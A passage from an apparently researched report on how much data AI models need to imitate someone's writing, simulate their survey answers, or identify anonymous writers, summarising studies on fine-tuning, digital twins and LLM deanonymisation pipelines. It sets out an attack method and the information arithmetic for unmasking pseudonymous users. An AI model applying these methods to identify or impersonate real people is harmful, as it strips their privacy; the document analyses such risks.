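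Consistent writers were easier to imitate. For five of the six models, the more a person's reviews differed from one another, the further the imitation was from them. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.38 and 0.51 for the other four. Three similar reviews probably give the model a clear pattern to follow, while three very different ones may not represent how the person usually writes. The scoring may also contribute, because no single text can be close to all of a person's samples when they are far apart, so even a perfect imitation would have a larger average distance.

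An unusual style made no reliable difference. If Hanna's forum posts all follow the same habits, even ordinary ones, a model could imitate them more easily than the posts of someone who switches between jokes and long technical explanations.

Each model also kept some of its own style. Gupta and Ishihara trained software to identify whether a review came from a human or from one of the six models, and it was correct about 87% of the time. This may explain why extra samples help so little. A prompt can describe or demonstrate someone's style, but it doesn't change the weights that produce the model's usual style.

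### Fine-tuning on an author's works

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and gives much better results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of award-winning authors with imitations by 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and three AI models received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of a passage of up to 450 words. Readers compared one human and one AI text without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage.

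Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They divided the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and trained the model to write each excerpt from a description of its content. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They compare the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI text wins, then:

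odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' result for style after fine-tuning, an odds ratio of 8.16, therefore means that the AI text won about 74% of comparisons. The table converts all the results this way.

| Readers and question | AI wins with 20 excerpts in the prompt | AI wins after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
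| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The experts were the same 28 writers, though none judged their own texts. The 516 general readers had college degrees but no special training in writing. In the prompting experiment, experts agreed with each other moderately well about style (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). General readers hardly agreed (0.10), so their even split may reflect differing or uncertain judgments more than it reflects the imitations being equally good.

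Most readers judged the AI texts, after fine-tuning, to be closer to the author's style than a skilled human's attempt. A skilled human is a demanding comparison, but the result doesn't show that readers would mistake the AI texts for the author's own work. The two columns differ in models and authors as well as training, since the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors.

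Fine-tuning probably helped partly by removing the model's usual style. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts had tended to reject prompted texts with high detection scores, and the number of clichés explained part of that tendency. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer measurably affected their choices.

Training runs covered roughly 0.9 to 11 million tokens per author, including any repeated passes, and within that range the amount of text had no clear relationship with success. A model may therefore need less text than the smallest collection tested to beat a trained human imitator, but the experiment can't show how much less. The token range is estimated from the cost of fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words, which was $25 to $276 per author, at the stated price of $25 per million tokens.

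### Later evidence on fine-tuning

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers, but it comes from the same research team and uses the same set-up, so it is not an independent replication. It adds interviews with the writers after the experiment. Many argued, when they learned that they had preferred AI texts, that the value of writing lies more in process and intention than in the quality of the result. As independent support, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The quiz supports their finding about quality more than the one about imitation, because liking a passage doesn't mean that it sounds like a particular author.

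Studies with software judges have found similar results. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning raised scores for writing style and narrative voice close to the maximum in English and Dutch.

*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used six classifiers to judge imitations of 30 literary authors. The style score was based on how often the classifiers attributed passages to the intended author. When the instructions specified what a passage should be about, GPT-4 with prompting alone scored 11%. A smaller model fine-tuned on the authors' texts scored 44%, but it also reused many word sequences from its training data.

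In their own method, Wang, Lau and colleagues first train a model on plain restatements of an author's passages to find which internal signals mainly carry content. They then suppress those signals while the model learns from the original passages. This raised the style score to 55% and cut the overlap with the training texts from 47 to 27 on a 100-point scale. A model can therefore write more recognisably like an author while copying less. They caution that copied text may still account for part of the apparent style, and they did not use human judges.

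All the authors in the experiments with expert readers were well known, and GPT-4o's original training probably included some of their work and writing about it. The experiments therefore don't show how well fine-tuning would work for a private person with a few hundred emails or posts. Wang, Tripto and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study of everyday writers, partly because such people usually provide too little text.

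### A username and no samples

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested how well a model could imitate people using only what it had retained from training. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 accounts on the discussion site Reddit and the name of a forum each account used. The model wrote two comments in each account's style without seeing any of the account's real comments. They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. An imitation counted as successful if the model named the account for at least one of the two comments.

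The results depended on whether Opus 5.5 had rated the username as familiar and whether it could name the account as the author of a real comment.

| Familiar username? | Identified from a real comment? | Accounts | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Yes | No | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| No | Yes | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| No | No | 149 | 0 |

Knowing a username was not enough for Opus 5.5 to write like that user. Most of its successes were with accounts whose writing it could also recognise, and even with those it failed more often than not. Imitating someone recognisably appears to be harder than recognising their real comments.

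The main weakness is that the same model wrote and judged the comments. If Opus 5.5 associates a username with a hobby or turn of phrase, it can put that detail in the comment and later use it to name the account. The association might be wrong, or mean nothing to people who know the account. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test human readers. They also didn't test whether the imitations reproduced the person's style or only their interests. The experiment shows that a model can turn retained information about some pseudonymous users into new text that it can link to them, which the few-shot experiments with everyday writers did not test.

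Familiarity is also only an indirect measure of how much of a person's writing was in the training data. Nobody outside the company can count how many of each account's comments Opus 5.5 was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how many posts a model needs to write like someone.

### Samples or weights

None of these experiments compared prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining for the same group of writers, but together they suggest that the number of samples in the prompt matters least once there are a few. Going from two samples to ten changed little, and even with 20 excerpts by famous authors, the model's imitations didn't convince expert readers. It seems to matter more whether the model was trained on the person's writing, in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

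The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, because human readers judged the results. A model can also imitate some people without being given samples, because they already appear in its training data, but the evidence for this rests on a model's judgment of its own work. This earlier exposure may also have helped fine-tuning succeed with famous authors. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning a model on writers it had never encountered and asking people who know their writing to judge the results.

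By contrast, a single reference photo can be enough to reproduce a face. Developers train the image systems that do this to put a stranger's face into a new picture, whereas they train general chatbots to write in a style of their own. A language model trained specifically to copy a writer from a short sample might need much less text than these experiments suggest.

If Hanna's 300 forum posts average 100 words, they total 30,000 words, fewer than in a typical book from the fine-tuning experiment. Pasting a few of them into a prompt would probably produce text about her usual subjects that still sounds like a chatbot. Fine-tuning on all of them might work better, but the experiment used complete works, so it doesn't show whether 30,000 words are enough. A model could imitate her from her username alone only if it had retained her posts from pretraining, and 300 posts don't guarantee that.

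## How much must a model be told about someone to predict their answers?

A model can predict many of a person's survey answers without knowing anything about the person, because many questions have one answer that most people give. Adding a few demographic facts helps little. A broad interview helps much more, and a fifth of a two-hour interview provides most of the gain. But the data have to cover the subject of the new questions. In one large test on unrelated studies, hundreds of survey answers per person helped no more than basic demographics.

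A digital twin answers new questions as a particular person would. Building one usually requires only a prompt that contains the person's data, with no training.

### Normalised accuracy

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so even an excellent twin will miss some of their answers. Researchers therefore often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

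normalised accuracy = (share of answers where the twin agrees with the person) / (share where the person agrees with themselves when asked again)

Suppose Hanna answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85.

A program can score well above zero on this scale without using any information about Hanna. If 60 of her answers are also the most common ones, a program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 0.75. Her twin gets 8 more answers right, out of a possible 20, so it closes 40% of the gap between that program and predicting Hanna as well as she predicts herself.

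### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, tested AI simulations of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, took a personality test and played several economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

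The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and scores the twins on the 150 survey questions left after the team removed 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions. The table's last column and the 0.75 are calculated from the accuracies.

| What the model knew | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
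| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

An earlier version of the study, with GPT-4o, reported normalised accuracies of 0.83 from interviews, 0.86 with survey answers added and 0.74 from demographics.

On this measure, twins built from a two-hour interview score only 0.11 higher than twins built from a person's age, gender, race and political views. This small difference is misleading because the demographic twins captured little about individuals. They were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while the interview twins closed half of the remaining gap.

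A comparison with a "blank" twin, which received no information about anyone, supports this. Among 200 participants, the demographic twins' answers matched the blank twin's on 75% of questions and the person's on 61%. For twins with both interview and survey data, the figures were 64% and 73%. Where these twins' answers differed from the blank twin's, they matched the person's 67% of the time.

Some of the gain comes from answers the model can find in the interview or infer from it. The interviews contained direct answers to about 10% of a person's survey questions and gave a reasonable basis for inferring another 31%. For example, someone who mentions being on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. But interview twins also did 5 points better than demographic twins on questions whose answers weren't stated or clearly implied in the transcript, and Park and colleagues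 can't fully explain why.

Several members of the team have since founded, or hold shares in, companies that simulate human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before they had these ties.

### Where the curve flattens

To test how much of the interview mattered, Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each person's questions and answers. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20%, about 1,300 words, provided roughly three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

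Less than a fifth of the interview could be enough for most of the gain. The experiment tested no amount between a fifth and none, the range where accuracy must rise fastest. But the fifth it used was selected at random from the whole interview, so it still covered many subjects. The first 24 minutes, which were mostly about life history, family and friends, might have worked less well.

The wording of the interview answers mattered little. Twins given a bullet-point summary of the interview kept 91% of the interview's advantage. Imitating someone's writing style is different, because the model has to copy the wording itself.

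Adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy by 3.3 points, more than the last four-fifths of the interview did.

### Which questions are predictable

The usefulness of each source depended on the type of question. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Type of question | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
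| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Personality test items | 35% | 40% | 45% | 47% | 57% |

On questions about facts and behaviour, twins built from interviews came within five points of how consistently people answered the same questions themselves. People had stated or implied 70% of those answers in their interviews, compared with 26% of their answers about political attitudes. Knowing a person's other attitudes helped more in predicting an attitude than knowing their life story.

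The twins did worst on the economic games, in which participants decided how much real money to give, send or contribute to others. None of the twins predicted these choices better than guessing each game's average choice. Interview twins barely predicted which participants would be more generous. Within each game, the correlation between their choices and the participants' averaged 0.11, compared with 0.04 for demographic twins and 0.44 for participants' own choices two weeks later.

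The earlier version of the study reported a much better-sounding result for the games, a normalised correlation of 0.66. That measure compares a person's choices across all the games with the twin's, so a high score largely reflects knowing which games lead people in general to hand over more money. Park and colleagues found no transcript that stated how the person would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases.

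### Hundreds of survey answers

Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, contains far more structured data per person. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) reports that 2,058 people each answered 500 questions, and that the designers held back 88 of these for testing. The answers cover demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and buying decisions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that digital twins given the other answers had an accuracy of about 0.72 on the held-out questions, or 0.88 after normalisation.

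A later mega-study by Peng and colleagues used the same people's data to predict their answers in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarise the results:

| What the twin knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of the person's survey data | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

A model given hundreds of a person's answers did not predict that person's responses measurably better than one given 14 demographic facts, and neither did much better than a model told nothing about the person. The correlation between the predicted answers and people's real ones averaged only about 0.2.

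The accuracies look high because near misses earn partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. A twin that always chooses 4 scores at least 0.5.

Park and colleagues found a large benefit from personal data, while the mega-study found almost none. The subject of the questions probably explains more of this gap than partial credit, which makes differences look smaller. The General Social Survey asks about many of the same areas of life as Park and colleagues' interview, and other answers from the survey are even closer to the ones being predicted. The mega-study asked about new situations, as the economic games did, and in those games the extra data didn't help Park and colleagues' twins either. A better model probably doesn't explain the gap, because their combined data improved on demographics by about 12 percentage points with both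 GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Data that already exist

Few people have given a two-hour interview so that someone could simulate them, but companies and survey institutes hold years of answers and customer records that they collected for other purposes. Two studies from 2026 used long-running household surveys to test twins built from such data.

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in a German household survey, whose 2023 round alone includes more than 900 questions and answers per person. They ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied, and gave three open models progressively larger shares of the ranked list. Accuracy and correlation with people's real answers both rose with more data, but the gains shrank once the models had three-quarters of the list. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses, and the highest correlation was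 0.59.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted only exact matches and found much smaller benefits from personal information. It used a Dutch household survey to predict people's 2023 answers from earlier data. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's past answers plus the most relevant individual answers.

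The models were given information from one-off surveys on various topics and had to predict answers to recurring surveys about health, work, family and politics. This mismatch may be one reason the past answers added so little. The study didn't measure how consistently people answered when asked the same questions again, so its results can't be normalised against that consistency.

Jia and colleagues found that twins did best on questions with few answer options and on those where most people agree. They did worst on subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers. A twin of Hanna would therefore be most accurate on the questions whose answers tell us least about her.

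### Choosing and organising the data

Organising the data better might still help when adding more brings diminishing returns. Ye and colleagues turned the survey histories of 100 people in Twin-2K-500 into three-part profiles covering each person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Compared with the raw answers, these profiles raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points in one small GPT-5.4 model and 1.19 in another. Most of the improvement came from the part about values. Letting the model that wrote the profiles draw bolder conclusions made no detectable difference.

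Kinzinger and Hartmann, however, found that raw past answers worked better than a narrative summary, and in Park and colleagues' study, using summaries lowered the score by slightly less than a point. No format always works best, and the differences are small compared with the gain from having relevant data at all.

A model can predict better from a few well-chosen answers than from a person's full survey history. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether people would buy a product at a given price. Their software selected seven survey questions about limiting one's spending and liking distinctive brands, and developed a rule for when each should affect the prediction. With only those answers and rules, a small model was right 62.3% of the time in one survey round and 62.6% in another, compared with 57.3% and 55.8% when it had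 the full history. Larger models given the full history did not do measurably better than the small model with seven answers.

The test covered only 30 people and 20 products. Deng and colleagues also developed the rule using the purchase answers of 20 other people, so the prediction didn't rely on seven answers alone. 62% is modest for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing is right half the time and people repeated their own answers 85% of the time.

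### Low error without personal information

A twin can have a low average error even if it has learned nothing about the person. Suppose eight out of ten people score 4 for openness on a personality test and the other two score 2. Predicting a 4 for everyone produces an average error of only 0.4 points, but it is wrong about both people who differ from the rest.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used data from 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test and written at least 25 posts, averaging 867 words in total per user. Four models read each user's posts and completed a 60-item personality questionnaire as that user. The researchers then gave the models the same questionnaire without any posts, and also compared the results with scores drawn at random from the general population.

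For openness, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 on a 1-to-5 scale when it answered the items one by one, compared with 0.68 for the random scores. But two smaller models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

Beating random scores is weak evidence that a model predicts well, because always guessing the average also beats them. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a guess drawn at random from it is off by 1.13σ on average, while guessing the mean is off by 0.80σ. Guessing the mean therefore reduces the error by 29%, which would lower an error of 0.68 to about 0.48.

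The size of the error also differed between users, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4's error for openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. This would happen if GPT-4 gave almost everyone a high score. Across models and traits, people with unusually high or low scores were generally harder to predict than those in the middle.

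The posts sometimes helped, but not consistently across models or traits. When Llama 3.1 completed the whole questionnaire at once, the posts cut its error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68.

When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, most still couldn't reliably give matching answers, so missing information was only part of the problem. GPT-4 did this most convincingly, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism.

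They also tested whether longer texts help by giving GPT-4 increasing portions of the six longest texts. The error sometimes fell as the text grew, but in other cases it fluctuated, stayed flat or rose. When they compared all four models on a single long text, the errors showed no common downward trend either. This is good evidence that extra text doesn't always bring a twin closer to the person, but only weak evidence that it doesn't help on average, because six people are too few. A model that starts with an average guess can also be right about someone by luck and then get worse as it reads more.

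The models in this experiment were old and most of the texts were short, but Park and colleagues' results with a newer model partly support the objection. On the same five personality traits, their demographic twins had an average error of 0.65, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Adding a two-hour interview reduced the error only to 0.57, and adding survey answers as well reduced it to 0.47. People's own answers two weeks later differed from their first answers by 0.30.

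Still, the interview twins reproduced some of the differences between people. Their trait scores correlated with the participants' real scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.86 between the participants' own scores when they retook the test. Twins that all gave the average answer would show no such correlation. The objection therefore applies strongly to claims based only on average error, but less to twins that were given broad personal data and did better than a version given none.

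If Hanna's 300 forum posts total 30,000 words, they are more than four times as long as one of Park and colleagues' interviews. But an interviewer asks about many parts of life, while her posts may be mostly about the forum's subject. The Facebook experiment is the closest of these studies to her situation, and its users wrote far less. Her posts would probably help most in predicting her answers about topics she discusses there. Predicting those answers well would not show whether the posts reveal enough about her personality to make persuasion more effective.

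### Whether a twin reproduces a person

Predicting someone's answers well doesn't require a model of them as a person. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on other participants' answers to each question. Given a participant's remaining survey answers and demographics, this method predicted 72.6% of their answers correctly. The best twins, which also had the interviews, reached 72.8%. A twin is more flexible, since the decision trees can't hold a conversation or answer a question that nobody else has answered, but its accuracy alone doesn't show that it thinks like the person.

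The twins also differed from people in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. When Park and colleagues twice ran the twins that had interview and survey data, the twins gave the same answer 95% of the time, while people repeated 80% of their answers. The twins' attitudes also matched their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the participants. A conservative who holds a few liberal views might therefore have a twin that is more uniformly conservative. In five psychology experiments, what the experimenters changed typically had about five times as large an effect on the twins as on people.

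This may matter little for someone's privacy. An employer or insurer who wants to know one fact about Hanna doesn't need a faithful copy of her. The twins' stated probabilities were still well calibrated in the survey test, meaning that answers given a 90% probability were right about 90% of the time. Someone using a twin could act only on the answers most likely to be true.

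## How little text is enough to identify an anonymous writer?

About 125 words can be enough to identify a writer whose published work was in the model's training data, but even a full blog post may not be enough for other writers. The amount needed depends on how much signed writing or other information about the person exists elsewhere. AI agents can even identify someone who has published nothing under their own name, by searching the web for a person who matches the facts mentioned in the text.

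### Thirty-three bits

Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, since log₂(8,000,000,000) is 32.9. A fact that applies to a share s of all people supplies:

bits = −log₂(s)

The bits from independent facts add up. If two facts each apply to 1 in 1,000 people and a third applies to 1 in 10,000, together they supply 33.2 bits (10.0 + 10.0 + 13.3, with each figure rounded separately).

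Ordinary details can add up to this much. Suppose Hanna never mentions her name, but her posts reveal that she lives in a town of 80,000 people (16.6 bits), works as a piano tuner (13.3 bits, if 1 in 10,000 people do) and has her birthday in March (3.6 bits). Together, these details provide 33.5 bits.

Thirty-three bits of information are barely enough to identify one person. With 33.2 bits, an average of 0.8 other people still match by coincidence, so the chance that the writer is the only match is about 45%. Adding one independent fact that is true of 1 in 100 people raises that chance to 99%.

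Real facts often overlap. Knowing that Hanna writes in German adds little if a reader already knows that her town is in Germany. But an attacker rarely has to search the whole world. If they know that she belongs to a forum with 10,000 members, 13.3 bits are enough to pick out her account. Even a unique combination of facts doesn't reveal a name unless another source links those facts to one.

### Postcodes, films and phone locations

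Long before language models could read forum posts, researchers showed that a few facts can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) summarises three well-known results. Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a handful of film preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four moments is enough to single out 95% of the people in mobile phone datasets.

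Sweeney's result fits the arithmetic. Singling out one person in the US population takes around 28 bits. Gender gives 1 bit, a date of birth within an 80-year span about 15, and one of roughly 30,000 populated ZIP codes about 15 more. The total of 31 is slightly more than the 28 needed, and some people share all three facts because ZIP codes differ greatly in population.

All three studies used structured data, such as tables of ratings or locations, which software can compare directly. Forum posts don't list the writer's job or home town in a separate field. A skilled investigator could work these out by reading the posts, but this took hours, so most people who weren't important enough to investigate stayed anonymous.

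### Many posts and a web search

Language models can do this reading cheaply. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers had names, usernames and other direct identifiers removed from the summaries. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

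The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so its precision was 90%. It gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52% and precision was 72% to 90%.

A web search is hard to study because researchers can't control what it returns or vary the number of candidates. For a larger test, Lermen and colleagues therefore started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their method has four stages:

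1. A language model extracts identifying details, such as jobs and interests, from each account's posts.
2. A search compares these summaries with the LinkedIn profile and shortlists the 100 most similar accounts.
3. Other models choose the likeliest account on the shortlist and check it more closely.
4. A confidence score determines whether the system names that account or gives no answer.

The older method in the table adapts the Netflix attack. It compares 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight.

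| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The search alone found many of the right accounts, but its similarity scores didn't reliably separate them from close but incorrect matches. Most of the gain at 99% precision came from having a model reason about the candidates.

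Adding candidates made the task only slightly harder. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, or about two percentage points each time the pool doubled. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates, though they tested nothing near that size.

These tests don't show how many words or posts are enough to identify someone. The method relies mostly on what people say about themselves and much less on how they write, so one post that names the writer's employer may be more useful than fifty posts about the weather.

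### One shared film or ten

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues did measure how identification success changed with the amount of data, counted in films. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They split each user's activity into two accounts, one for the main community and one for the smaller ones, reduced both to film reviews, and tried to match them.

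At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Nearly half of the users were in the one-film group, so overall recall was 8.5%.

Picking one user out of 9,781 takes 13.3 bits of information. A film that 10% of users discuss supplies 3.3 bits, so four such films would be enough if users discussed each one independently of the others. In practice the films supply less, because people who discuss one horror film tend to discuss others. A person's comments about a film can add more information than its title alone, for example if they praise the same scene in both places.

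The researchers compared different people rather than varying the number of films for each person. Users who share ten films probably also write longer and more detailed reviews, which may explain part of the rise.

### Accounts that people had already linked

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so they probably mention employers and projects more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Removing their names doesn't remove these details. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may therefore be too high for accounts that are really anonymous.

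They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over, because a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile. Even if they are right, precision can fall when the system identifies fewer people correctly. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system named the wrong account for about 0.5% of its targets. If it identified only 5% of more careful users and named the wrong account just as often, its precision would be about 92%.

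Splitting one account in two avoids the problem of self-linked profiles, but both halves come from someone who was using a single account, while a person with a separate secret account may use it for quite different subjects. In one such test, Lermen and colleagues divided Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, with a year's gap between them. They still matched a third of users at 99% precision, but each part could contain hundreds of comments.

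The researchers also tested the agent on people who hadn't revealed their identity. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had described their past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, though they couldn't check them against confirmed identities. This test is closer to a real case, but scientists who describe published research are unusually easy to look up.

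### When most targets have no match

In the main tests, every person had a matching account among the candidates. In reality, an attacker who looks for someone's secret account often doesn't know whether one exists. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, T is the share the attack identifies correctly and M is the share it matches to the wrong person. Among targets without a match, F is the share for whom the attack names an account.

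Suppose an attacker tries to match anonymous writers to a set of known people. When a writer is in the set, the attacker names the right person 45% of the time and the wrong person 0.4% of the time. When a writer isn't in the set, the attacker still names someone 0.1% of the time. The share of names that are correct is then 99% if every anonymous writer is in the set, 81% if 1 in 100 is, and 31% if 1 in 1,000 is. The attacker can require more confidence before naming anyone, but will then find fewer people.

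Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only 1 in 10,000 targets had a match, one version of their attack could find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. This estimate is much less certain than it sounds, because that precision requires no more than about one false alarm per million people without a match, and the experiment included only about 5,000 such people. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 5,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms in a sample that size, but precision would be only about 4%.

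### One text and no search

A model may not need a long profile or a web search to identify a writer if it retained enough about them from training. Desai and colleagues, who ran the username-only imitation test described above, also gave models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it. The models had no search tools, list of candidates or other writing samples.

Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship ever became public. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, allowing for small differences such as a missing middle name, or 50.2% counting only exact matches. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, and the open model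 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

An earlier version of the study used a small set of private reviews. In November, *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had named the writer of 56% of them, and quoted the researchers' caution that only six people had written the reviews. The ICML result shows that the high rate wasn't limited to those six.

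Reviewers are still much easier to identify than most people, because there are few of them and they have usually published papers under their own names on subjects close to those they review. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The maximum possible was 84.1%, because some reviewers weren't on the list. The list reduces the information needed to identify a reviewer from 33 bits to about 12.

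An attacker can also use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to believe. On recent public texts of several kinds, Fable 5.2 identified the author only 27% of the time. For the quarter of texts where it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, and these answers included about four-fifths of all its correct ones. Rewriting the text with AI lowers the success rate, and models occasionally refuse to answer, but neither reliably prevents identification.

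### What someone writes about and how they write

A model can name the right writer without recognising their writing style. Among 1,559 recent public reviews from scientific journals, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work, but only 17% of the time when it didn't.

Desai and colleagues tested the role of the topic more directly with 34 new papers about language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 part of the information about each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases when the model had five keywords, and in 53% when it had the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76% of the papers.

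Topic therefore explains much of the success in identifying authors, at least for research papers. The full text helped further, but that could reflect the authors' choice of methods and examples as well as their style. The distinction between topic and style matters for privacy mainly because they are hard to hide in different ways. Someone who changes their punctuation can still be identified if they are the only person who keeps bringing up the same obscure problem.

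### How much the model already knows

Desai and colleagues tested how the amount a Reddit user has already written affects whether a model can identify them. They used 1,258 comments by 860 users, all posted after 22 September 2026 so that the models couldn't have memorised them from pretraining, and counted each user's posts in the same community over the previous year. Fable 5.2 named the right username for 2% of comments by users with no earlier activity there, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% for users with more than 500.

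This shows how identification varies with the amount of a person's writing that was already public, when the unsigned text is a single comment. The relationship is approximate because post counts only roughly indicate what was in the training data. Results also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may include more programming forums in their training data.

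Part of the effect could come from guessing the best-known regulars. If a few people write a large share of the comments in a small forum, a model that always names one of them will often be right about prolific users without recognising anyone's writing. But guessing can't explain the whole result, because Fable 5.2 named the right author in all five runs for 93% of comments by the 39 users it had rated most familiar, so it could tell many regulars apart.

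Those ratings came from asking the model to rate how well it knew a username from 0 to 3. For Opus 5.5, the ratings separated the accounts the model could identify from the rest with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of recent posts. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

Longer reasoning can partly make up for having less data about someone. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and varied how long it reasoned before answering.

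| How familiar the model said the account was | Correct with least reasoning | Correct with most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 7.7% |
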